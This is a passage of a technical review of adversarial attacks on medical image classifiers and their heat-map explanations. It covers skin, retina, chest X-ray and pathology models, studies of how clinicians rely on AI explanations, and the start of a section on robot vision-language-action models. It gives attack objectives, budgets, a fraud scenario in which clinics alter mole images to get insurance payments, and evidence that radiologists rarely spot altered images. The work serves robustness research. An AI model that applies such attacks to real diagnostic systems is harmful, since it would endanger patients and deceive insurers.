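Most of the experiments so far used photographs of everyday objects. In medical images, a lesion may cover only a few pixels, contrast is often low, and diseased tissue can look much like healthy tissue. Attacks change the predictions of medical models too, and they can move a heat map without changing the diagnosis. On a plain ViT, the maps from one explainer, AttnLRP, stayed almost intact under attack, but the attack may have been too weak to test the explainer properly.

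### Attacks on skin, retina and chest heat maps

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on heat maps. The experiments used three datasets from MedMNIST, a family of standardized medical image collections: 10,015 skin lesions in seven classes, 109,309 retinal scans in four classes, and 5,856 chest X-rays of children with or without pneumonia. All images measured 224 by 224 pixels.

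The eight models were four CNNs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four transformers (a plain ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT). PiT reduces the number of tokens in deeper layers, and MedViT is a medical design that mixes convolutions with attention. The models' accuracy on clean images was between 91% and 95%.

The study ran eight of its ten explainers only on the CNNs and the other two, AttnLRP and LibraGrad, only on the transformers. LibraGrad corrects imbalances in a transformer's gradients, and the study combined it with Grad-CAM++. Because no explainer ran on both types of network, the results can't show whether ViTs or CNNs have steadier maps.

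The attack had full access to the model and the explainer. With a budget of 2/255 and up to 100 steps, it minimized

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in P} M_i(x+\delta) \;+\; \lambda\, L\big(F(x+\delta),\,\hat y\big),$$

where M is the attribution map, P contains the k highest-scoring pixels of the original map, ŷ is the original prediction and λ is 0.0001. The first term lowers the scores of the pixels that mattered most, and the second discourages a change of label. The algorithm also rejects any perturbed image whose label differs from the original, so every prediction stayed the same. Each explainer faced the attack on 100 randomly chosen images per model and dataset.

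### The spatial agreement score

SSIM and similar measures compare two heat maps pixel by pixel. They can report a large change when a highlight has moved by only one pixel, which a doctor would hardly notice. Repetto and colleagues therefore introduced an agreement score, ρ, that allows for small shifts. It replaces each value in a map with the average of the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels, then divides by the total so that the values sum to one. If D_a and D_b are the two resulting maps and D̄ is their average, then

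$$\rho = 1 - \frac12\sum_i D_{a,i}\log_2\frac{D_{a,i}}{\bar D_i} - \frac12\sum_i D_{b,i}\log_2\frac{D_{b,i}}{\bar D_i}.$$

The two sums form the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. The score ρ is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no highlighted pixel. If a region holding 30% of a map's importance loses all of it to a region that had none, ρ is 0.70.

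Small shifts lower ρ sharply. When a single bright pixel moves by one pixel, ρ is 0.67, and when it moves by three, ρ is 0, although three pixels are a small fraction of the width of a 16-pixel ViT patch.

ρ can also be high when a map has changed in an important way. Suppose a map gives one region 70% of the importance and another 30%, and an attack reverses the shares. A doctor would now look at the other region first, but ρ is still 0.88. Speckled maps score high because averaging makes them more uniform. By a rough calculation, two unrelated maps of random noise, with negative values set to zero as in the study, have a ρ of about 0.9. The score is therefore hard to interpret without SSIM.

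### AttnLRP and LibraGrad under attack and noise

The study also applied three ordinary disturbances: lower contrast, JPEG compression, and speckle noise (graininess from the imaging equipment). The table gives the average ρ for the plain ViT and MedViT.

| Images and model | Explainer | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin, ViT | AttnLRP | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
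| Skin, ViT | LibraGrad | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Skin, MedViT | AttnLRP | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Skin, MedViT | LibraGrad | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Retina, ViT | AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Retina, ViT | LibraGrad | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Retina, MedViT | AttnLRP | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Retina, MedViT | LibraGrad | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Chest, ViT | AttnLRP | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
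| Chest, ViT | LibraGrad | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Chest, MedViT | AttnLRP | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chest, MedViT | LibraGrad | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Under attack, AttnLRP on the plain ViT kept an agreement of 0.87 to 0.96 and an SSIM of 0.92 to 1.00. LibraGrad on MedViT fell to about 0.3 on skin and chest images. Based on these results alone, a hospital would choose AttnLRP as its explainer.

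Ordinary disturbances mostly reverse this order. Across all four transformers, LibraGrad had the higher agreement in 20 of 24 comparisons under JPEG compression and speckle noise, and in all 12 under lower contrast, though AttnLRP usually still had the higher SSIM. Agreement probably differs because Grad-CAM++ produces broad patches of colour that still overlap after a small shift, while AttnLRP scores individual pixels, and the 3 by 3 averaging compensates for only very small shifts.

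Some of the change in the maps under JPEG compression and speckle also reflects changed diagnoses, since a map should change when the prediction does. JPEG compression reduced the plain ViT's accuracy on skin images from 93% to 80%. Lower contrast is a cleaner test because accuracy stayed above 90% on all three datasets, but it still reduced AttnLRP's agreement on retinal scans to 0.62.

### A robust explainer or a weak attack?

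Near-perfect agreement under attack can mean that no small perturbation changes the explanation map much, or that the attack failed to find one that does. The algorithm's result doesn't show which is true. The algorithm starts with the unaltered image and replaces it only if it finds a perturbation that lowers the targeted scores and keeps the label. If the search fails, it returns the original image, and the explanation is counted as perfectly stable.

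Two features of the attack make such failures more likely. Repetto and colleagues moved each pixel in proportion to the raw gradient, not by a fixed amount as PGD normally does. To use the whole budget of 2/255 in 100 steps, a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1 has to move by an average of 0.00008 per step. If the gradient is very small, the pixel may never use the whole budget.

The attack can also lower its loss without changing which pixels the map highlights. If every score halves, the average of the top k scores halves too, but ρ stays at 1 because it uses each pixel's share of the total. AttnLRP may be especially prone to this because its scores are meant to add up to the logit, so a perturbation that slightly reduces the model's confidence could shrink the whole map without changing its pattern.

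The retinal scans give the strongest reason for doubt. The attack changed AttnLRP's maps less than JPEG compression did: agreement was 0.96 after the attack and 0.84 after compression. The comparison is not quite fair, because compression and lower contrast can change pixel values by far more than 2/255. Random noise limited to 2/255 would have been the right control, but the study reports neither that nor a stronger version of the attack, such as one with sign-based steps or several random starting points.

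The attack did work in some cases. It changed LibraGrad's maps on MedViT much more than lowering the contrast did, despite the tight budget. AttnLRP's maps also changed more as the budget rose from 1/255 to 16/255, so the steps cannot always have been too small to reach the limit. On MedViT, the attack lowered AttnLRP's agreement on skin images to 0.64.

The plain ViT's scores of 0.87 to 0.96 are only upper limits on worst-case agreement, because a better attack could lower them. Zheng and colleagues' attack on ordinary photographs changed AttnLRP maps almost completely, although it used eight times the budget and also changed the label.

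Similar doubts apply to SmoothGrad, which Repetto and colleagues call the most robust explainer for CNNs. On ResNet-50 and skin images, its agreement was 0.78 under attack, 0.77 under lower contrast, 0.77 under JPEG compression and 0.75 under speckle noise. On chest X-rays, all four values were between 0.74 and 0.76. Such different disturbances would not normally have such similar effects. SmoothGrad adds random noise each time it runs, so two maps of the same unaltered image also differ. If their agreement is also about 0.75, these scores measure SmoothGrad's randomness and contain little information about the attack.

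### How good the maps are before an attack

A stable map is of little use to a doctor if it highlights the wrong tissue. An early test of such maps on chest X-rays gave poor results. In *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) trained a ViT to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs, with 95% accuracy. They altered sets of pixels and measured how well a map's scores for those pixels correlated with the model's output, with 1 being a perfect match.

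The best explainer, the class-specific method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had an average correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.10 for Attention Rollout and 0.07 for LIME. For COVID-19 images, the best method's correlation fell to 0.07, so its maps were least informative for the disease of most interest. Rollout's 0.10 overstates its performance because Komorowski and colleagues ignored the sign of its correlations, which gives even a random map a positive average.

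Later studies disagree about which explainer is best. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout, a version of Rollout that weights attention by its gradients. They used images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans, and four transformers: ViT, DeiT, Swin and a ViT trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. In one test they deleted the highest-ranked pixels, and in the other they added those pixels to a blank or blurred image.

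Grad-CAM won 10 of 16 comparisons, tied one and lost five, which does not support their claim that it was consistently better. On blood cells, the plain ViT's average confidence during deletion was 0.60 with Grad-CAM and 0.42 with Gradient Attention Rollout, where lower is better. Grad-CAM's clear advantage was on DeiT and DINO. The study has no random ranking for comparison, so it can't show how much either method improves on chance.

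In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-B/16 models on images of bowel polyps, breast tumours, inflamed oesophagus and abnormal bones. They compared the explanation maps with boxes that medical experts drew around the disease in 50 images from each collection. Grad-CAM did worst. Last-layer attention was usually best at placing its highest point inside the box, while the class-specific method usually overlapped more with the box.

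On breast MRI, no method had an average overlap above 0.08. The highest point of Grad-CAM's map fell inside the box in at most 12% of images, compared with up to 52% for attention. The overlap measure exaggerates the failure for small tumours because it uses the tightest box around the top 5% of pixels, and one stray pixel in a far corner can stretch that box across the whole scan. Large boxes make a method look better than it is. In the oesophagus images, attention's highest point fell inside the box 98% of the time, even though the model had no pretraining and only 69% accuracy.

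Agreement with an expert also differs from faithfulness. The breast MRI models were about 79% accurate with pretraining, so they may have relied partly on tissue outside the marked area.

Deletion tests avoid this problem, but their results depend on how they remove part of the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined this on breast MRI volumes with a DINOv3 encoder that processes each scan slice by slice. It replaced patches with very dark, very bright or minimum-intensity values, or blocked them inside the attention calculation so that the model never used them. The table shows the area under the confidence curve as patches are removed in order of importance, where a lower value is better.

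| Method of removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very dark patches | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Very bright patches | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Blocked attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With very dark replacement patches, every explainer did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse. The replacement value was far outside the normal range of the scans, so the model's confidence probably collapsed after a few patches, whichever ones were removed. Blocking attention instead showed much clearer differences between the methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two in all four tests, so the removal method changed how far they beat random order more than it changed their rank.

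Grad-CAM's advantage came largely from using the class being explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, its score with blocked attention worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while ordinary Rollout, which never uses the class, scored 0.413. The model was only 57% accurate on a difficult three-class task, and the methods might rank differently on a stronger model.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, is the broadest comparison. It ranks 11 explainers on ResNet-50, a ViT with 32-pixel patches, and CLIP, using ten MedMNIST datasets. On average across six measures of faithfulness, localization and stability, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on the ViT, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP, whose image encoder has the same architecture as the ViT, so the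 best explainer depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

Methods with similar faithfulness scores often differed greatly in stability. The exact ranks may be unreliable, because those for the ViT and CLIP go up to 12 but the table lists only 11 explainers. The benchmark includes only correctly classified images, but doctors may need an explanation most when the model is wrong.

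None of these five studies tested AttnLRP, the explainer that looked most stable under attack, so there is no comparable evidence that its maps are faithful for medical ViTs.

### Attacks on medical predictions

Ordinary medical classifiers are as easy to fool as other image models. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) trained six models to detect bone fractures in X-rays. Five of them reused RobustBench networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The researchers froze those networks and trained only a new final layer, then attacked all six models with 10 steps of PGD at 4/255.

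| Model, as named in the study | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Fracture points in the top 5% of the saliency map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 32% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 26% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 21% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 33% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 17% |
| Standard (ordinary ResNet) | 93.5% | 0.0% | 10% |

The ordinary ResNet misclassified every attacked image, while the defended models kept between 69% and 87% accuracy. That is a large benefit for little work, since the defence came from training on everyday photographs. But these figures probably overstate the protection. Ten steps of PGD are a mild test compared with AutoAttack, and the test set has only 69 different fracture images, excluding rotated copies and duplicates.

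Orthopaedic surgeons marked the points that mattered for diagnosis on those 69 images. A map that highlighted a random 5% of the pixels would cover about 5% of the points. The ordinary model's saliency maps covered 10%, but its Integrated Gradients maps covered just under 4%, which is no better than chance. The defended models' saliency maps covered 17% to 33%.

Najafi and colleagues conclude that robust models give explanations closer to clinical reasoning. The results suggest this, but the study has only one undefended model, and the networks differ in size and design. "Revisiting" had the best coverage but only the fourth-highest accuracy under attack. The comparison with the surgeons' marks also doesn't test explanation attacks, because the study measured coverage on unattacked images.

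For skin disease, *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that a ViT had the highest accuracy on clean images but fell below ResNet-50 and VGG16 under attack. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 90.0%. On small MedMNIST images, *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports sharp drops for all four compact models under both the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The best model varied by dataset, so neither result supports a general ranking of ViTs and CNNs.

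The large encoders that many medical systems share are vulnerable too. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a single faint noise pattern that works on many tissue images. They optimized it to make an encoder's output for an altered image as different as possible from its output for the original. While optimizing, they hid random parts of the image and dropped some attention weights so that the pattern would not depend too closely on one model.

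The pattern was built on an encoder called UNI2-h and tested on new images of nine types of colorectal tissue. UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. The same pattern, unadjusted, reduced Virchow2's accuracy from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96% to 49%, although the attack had no access to either model. On tissue images from a different collection, accuracy fell by about 20%. Heat maps of the similarity between the class token and the patches also changed from showing clear tissue structures to showing scattered spots.

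*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) describes a more precise manipulation of medical ViTs. Unnoticeable changes to one image can make its internal representation match that of another. An attacker could therefore choose which image the altered one resembles to the model, not just disrupt the output.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is a larger transfer study, but it is much less reliable than its 3,500 experiments suggest. It reports that attacks built on one ViT fooled other ViTs 91% to 93% of the time on medical images, compared with 72% to 82% between CNNs. The models were trained on ImageNet and never fine-tuned on medical labels. The study also counted an attack as successful whenever a model misclassified the attacked image, even if it had also misclassified the image before the attack.

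The high transfer rates may mostly reflect errors the models would make without any attack, since a model trained to recognize dogs and cars will probably misclassify most tissue samples. Attack success on ViTs barely changed when the perturbation budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, which fits this explanation.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers by redrawing each X-ray with an image generator instead of adding noise to it. The generator follows a short text prompt with one adjustable word, and the attack changes that word's numerical representation until the classifier makes a mistake. The classifiers' AUROC for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, about the level of guessing.

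Such images have no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, so the disease they show might also change. Pal and colleagues therefore asked clinicians to read them. The reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of the images in a test with several diseases. For the other 26.2%, the classifier may have been responding to a real change in the picture, so only the images that clinicians read as before are clear evidence of a model error.

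### From benchmark images to hospital scans

Benchmark images are much smaller than hospital scans. The original MedMNIST images measure 28 by 28 pixels, and Kowsar and colleagues enlarged small images to 224 by 224. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so each 32-pixel patch of their ViT contains only the detail of about four by four original pixels. Repetto and colleagues used versions with a true resolution of 224 by 224, but even these lose small findings. On a chest X-ray showing an area 400 millimetres across, a 5-millimetre nodule would be less than 3 pixels wide, and one 16-pixel patch would cover almost 29 millimetres. A patch-level heat map could not show where in the patch the nodule lies.

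Full-size scans also change the attacker's task. Suppose the software shrinks an X-ray from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 before passing it to the model, making each new pixel the average of 100 old ones. Averaging would reduce independent random changes to the old pixels to about a tenth of their size. An attacker who knows about the resizing can avoid this by changing all 100 pixels in a block by the same amount. Resizing therefore protects mainly against attackers who don't know how the software prepares its images.

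Hospital software may also weaken an attack by adjusting contrast, reducing the number of brightness levels or compressing the file. Most experiments add the perturbation after these steps, directly to the model's input. Pal and colleagues note that smoothing, compression and denoising can remove much of an ordinary perturbation, but may not work against redrawn images, whose changes are part of the visible structure. Compression also did little to protect ViT-B/16 in 2021 tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues.

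Many diagnoses also depend on more than one image. A breast MRI scan has many slices, and a pathology slide is so large that software cuts it into thousands of patches. Wang and colleagues report results for single patches. To change the diagnosis for a whole slide, an attacker would have to alter enough patches to sway the combined result, and the noise pattern may also have to line up with the patch boundaries. A fixed pattern at least makes this practical, because the attacker can reuse it on every patch without recalculating it.

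### Attackers with access and a motive

Curl and colleagues assume a black-box attacker with a substitute model. This assumption is plausible in medicine, where many systems start from the same public encoders. The results for Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath show that such an attack can work, at least on tissue patches.

The attacker also needs access to the image. Someone who uploads a picture to a remote diagnosis service controls the file completely, as does a clinic that sends images to an insurer. The clinic may also have a financial motive. If the insurer's model approves payment only for lesions it labels malignant, the clinic could alter photographs of harmless moles to get paid for removing them. A human reviewer would see an ordinary photograph. Finlayson and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that small changes can reverse the diagnoses of skin and chest X-ray classifiers.

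An intruder inside a hospital could alter scans on their way from the scanner to the archive, but someone with that much access may have easier options, such as swapping two patients' files or editing the model's output. An adversarial perturbation makes most sense when the attacker can change the image but not the model's output, and needs the change to go unnoticed by a doctor who looks at the image.

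An attack that changes only the explanation has a less obvious motive, since the diagnosis stays the same. Repetto and colleagues suggest that false heat maps could mislead auditors or guide a biopsy to the wrong place. A company that wants its model to pass an audit is a plausible attacker, because it knows both the model and the explainer and may supply the test images. It could also alter the model itself, which might be easier. An outsider who wants to misdirect a biopsy, by contrast, must get the altered scan into the hospital's system, know or guess which explainer the hospital uses, and build a perturbation that survives file handling. Even then, the attack fails if the doctor ignores the heat map.

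## Studies of clinicians who use AI explanations

A heat map can protect a patient only if the clinician reading it notices a problem and acts on it. In experiments, doctors often follow wrong AI advice, even when the heat map highlights a part of the image unrelated to the disease. Explanations have improved decisions in some settings, but mostly when the AI was right. No published study appears to have shown clinicians heat maps altered by an adversarial attack, so the evidence on attacks is indirect.

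### Biased AI in a randomized study

In December 2023, the journal JAMA published an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians advice from deliberately biased AI models. The Hospitalist reports that 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed an online survey. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. The first two cases came without AI advice, the next six with it, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

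The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each AI prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a biased one. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

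Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The table shows how the advice changed this.

| AI model | Change without heat map | Change with heat map | Approximate accuracy, without and with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points | 76% and 77% |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points | 62% and 64% |

Without heat maps, the biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Most of this loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. Adding heat maps recovered only 2.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The maps also added 1.5 points when the model was sound. The two gains are so similar that there is little sign clinicians used the maps to spot errors. Jabbour had expected them to notice when the advice was based on the wrong part of the X-ray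 and disregard it.

The participants were younger than average and made their decisions in a web survey, without a real patient. They were not radiologists, who might understand the maps better. Someone who does not know what a heat map represents may see a highlighted rib as clutter rather than a warning.

If these effects were the same for every case, AI advice with heat maps would still raise average accuracy as long as less than a third of the advice came from the biased model. Without heat maps, the limit would be about a fifth. Attacks are probably much rarer than that, but because the attacker chooses the patient, average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm from an attack.

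### Overreliance among radiologists

Specialists also follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

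In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes that the AI had drawn around suspected findings. The table gives their accuracy.

| Radiologist | AI right, no boxes | AI right, boxes | AI missed a finding, no boxes | AI missed a finding, boxes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 69.8% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 99.0% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
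| 3 | 63.5% | 85.4% | 41.7% | 58.3% |

Radiologist 2 was the most accurate of the three when the AI was right, and by far the least accurate when it missed something. The other two did slightly better with boxes even on the AI's misses. The percentages for those misses would fit a set of only 12 X-rays, so radiologist 2 may have gone from eight correct readings to two. Three readers are too few to show how common such a large drop is.

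Only one of these reader studies, *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), used a ViT. Radiologists looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, first with the ViT's prediction alone and then with a heat map as well. Sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs they found, rose from 64% to 65%, and specificity stayed at 84%. According to the study's counts, when the ViT missed a collapsed lung, the radiologists found it in 49 of 120 readings before they saw the map and in 51 afterwards. When the ViT raised a false alarm, they rejected it in 70 of 90 readings both times. The heat maps therefore helped the radiologists correct almost none of the model's errors that they had first accepted.

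Better maps might not have helped much. The same study included artificial heat maps drawn from the true outlines of the collapsed lung. The radiologists rated these maps useful in only 19 of 30 cases when the model was right, and not useful in 26 of 30 when it had missed the disease.

### Convincing explanations of wrong advice

The JAMA study deliberately used maps that looked wrong, but an attacker would prefer a map that looks right. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that varied in correctness. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the AI's label alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a short written explanation, and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1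 to 7.

An explanation can be mostly correct even when the label is wrong. For example, it may describe a real shadow on the lung while the AI names the wrong disease. The experiment could therefore separate four situations:

| | Mostly correct explanation | Mostly incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Helped clinicians accept the right label | Made clinicians less accurate |
| AI wrong | Misled clinicians into agreeing with the AI | Helped clinicians notice the error |

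A joint attack aims for the bottom left cell, where the label is false but the map looks sensible. An explanation-only attack would produce the top right cell. An ordinary prediction attack that also scatters the heat map would fall in the bottom right, the only cell where the explanation works as a safeguard.

Written explanations alone made participants rely on the AI too much. Adding a heat map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful support overall. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists made the best use of a language model's advice when it reasoned step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, even though doctors are used to that format.

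The bottom right cell seems to contradict the JAMA study, where absurd maps did little good. The difference may come from how closely participants looked at the maps. Kayser and colleagues recruited people trained in reading chest X-rays, asked them after every image how useful the explanation had been, and doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth. Few hospitals give doctors such strong reasons to study a heat map, so the JAMA result may be closer to daily practice.

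### Where explanations helped

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images as melanoma or harmless mole. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

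Chanda and colleagues trained the model to explain its diagnoses, rather than computing heat maps afterwards. The training used features that dermatologists had marked and named, so the model could highlight a region and label it with the recognized sign of melanoma found there, which gives a doctor a specific claim to check. However, part of the gain may come from practice, because the dermatologists diagnosed the same images in both phases and saw the explanations in the later one.

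The same problem is more serious in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists scored 96.7% without Grad-CAM and 99.9% with it, but they always read the scans without the map first. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* also reports a benefit for radiologists who searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Only seven of those X-rays contained one, so finding one more lesion would raise a radiologist's sensitivity by 14 percentage points. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, annotations on the image helped doctors who were not radiologists, but all the advice in the experiment was correct.

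*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, so nearly all the improvement came from the prediction.

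Explanations can also lower clinicians' trust when the AI is wrong. The first of these reviews cites two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a similar finding from interviews about cancer staging. An explanation that let radiologists check individual lesions raised their confidence when it matched what they saw and lowered it when it revealed an error. They most trusted the explanation that resembled clinical reasoning. This is less reassuring because an explanation for a wrong answer can also resemble clinical reasoning.

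A 2026 experiment, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, suggests that checkable explanations might work because they help readers go back to the image. It used 18 correct and 6 incorrect recommendations about fluid around the lungs. But each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so the images with wrong advice may have been harder to read.

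### Whether doctors can see that an image is altered

A doctor who recognized the altered image would not need the heat map. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, is the most relevant study. They attacked two CNNs that read chest X-rays, and used seven explainers to produce the heat maps. A joint attack reduced the networks' AUROC from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, while the new heat maps had an SSIM of at least 0.76 with the originals. An explanation-only attack left the AUROC at 0.88 and shifted the heat maps towards the top right corner of the image.

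After practising on 150 labelled pairs, two radiologists then tried to pick out the altered X-ray in 270 pairs, each containing an original and an altered version. The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right in 44.8% of pairs, and the one with two years in 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience helped, but guessing would give about 50%, which could explain the higher score though not the lower one. The less experienced radiologist may have noticed a difference and systematically picked the wrong image, or left many pairs undecided. Neither score suggests that a radiologist could recognize an altered X-ray without the original beside it.

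The radiologists in this study saw only the X-rays. Zhang and colleagues had produced manipulated heat maps for the same images but did not test how the maps would affect a diagnosis.

Larger changes are easier to see. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. The altered images fooled the diagnostic model in 69% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists each recognized between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The best of them also recognized 94% of the real images as real, but the least experienced recognized only 61%.

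Training did not reliably help. After studying 100 pairs of real and altered images, one radiologist recognized 65% of the altered images, up from 51%, but the share of real images she recognized fell from 65% to 49%. She had become more likely to judge any image as altered, but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

### From wrong AI to attacked AI

Together, the reader studies and the attack experiments give reason to expect clinicians to miss attacks. Clinicians often accept wrong predictions, and a strange heat map does not reliably stop them. An attacker can produce a wrong prediction with a map that looks less strange than those in the JAMA study, and such a map might even reassure clinicians. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists called the heat map one of the most essential features of an AI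 system, and one said it "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

This inference could fail because an attack can make a model wrong about an obvious case. Respiratory failure is hard to diagnose, as the 73% baseline shows, so the clinicians in the JAMA study had good reason to rely on the AI. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch an attack that uses invisible noise, because the image still shows the disease. A radiologist who sees a large tumour is unlikely to accept the label "normal". An attacker could respond by choosing borderline cases, and the argument does not apply if nobody reads the images that the software marks as normal.

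Biased advice in the JAMA study mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that were absent, whereas an attack might hide a disease that is present. The experiment with AI boxes suggests that some radiologists are prone to missing findings, but it was far smaller than the JAMA study.

Wrong advice is probably rarer in practice than in these experiments, which would help an attacker. Participants saw wrong advice several times within about an hour, which gave them a chance to become suspicious. A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct predictions from the same system may check the next one less carefully.

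Evidence on whether explanation-only attacks would make clinicians less accurate is mixed. Heat maps changed accuracy by only about two points in the JAMA study, so a false map beside a correct diagnosis might do little harm. But Kayser and colleagues found that clinicians were less accurate when correct advice came with a poor explanation than when it came with none. A direct test would show clinicians false maps without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this design outside imaging, giving clinicians the AI's usual insulin dose with an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled. The same test with X-rays would need three versions of each case, one with the original heat map, one with an attacked map and one with no map.

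## Robot trials in simulation and in the laboratory

A robot acts on a wrong output within a fraction of a second, so a person has little chance to reject it first, as a radiologist can with a wrong label. In simulated tests published in 2026, a single patch in the camera's view caused several robot policies to go from completing most of their tasks to almost none. Tests on real robot arms have had similar results, but they are few and small. Researchers have barely begun to study how attacks affect explanations of robot policies.

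### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and outputs movements. Its image encoder is usually a pretrained ViT. OpenVLA, an open model that many attack studies use, combines DINOv2 and SigLIP. Another common model, π0, uses SigLIP alone.

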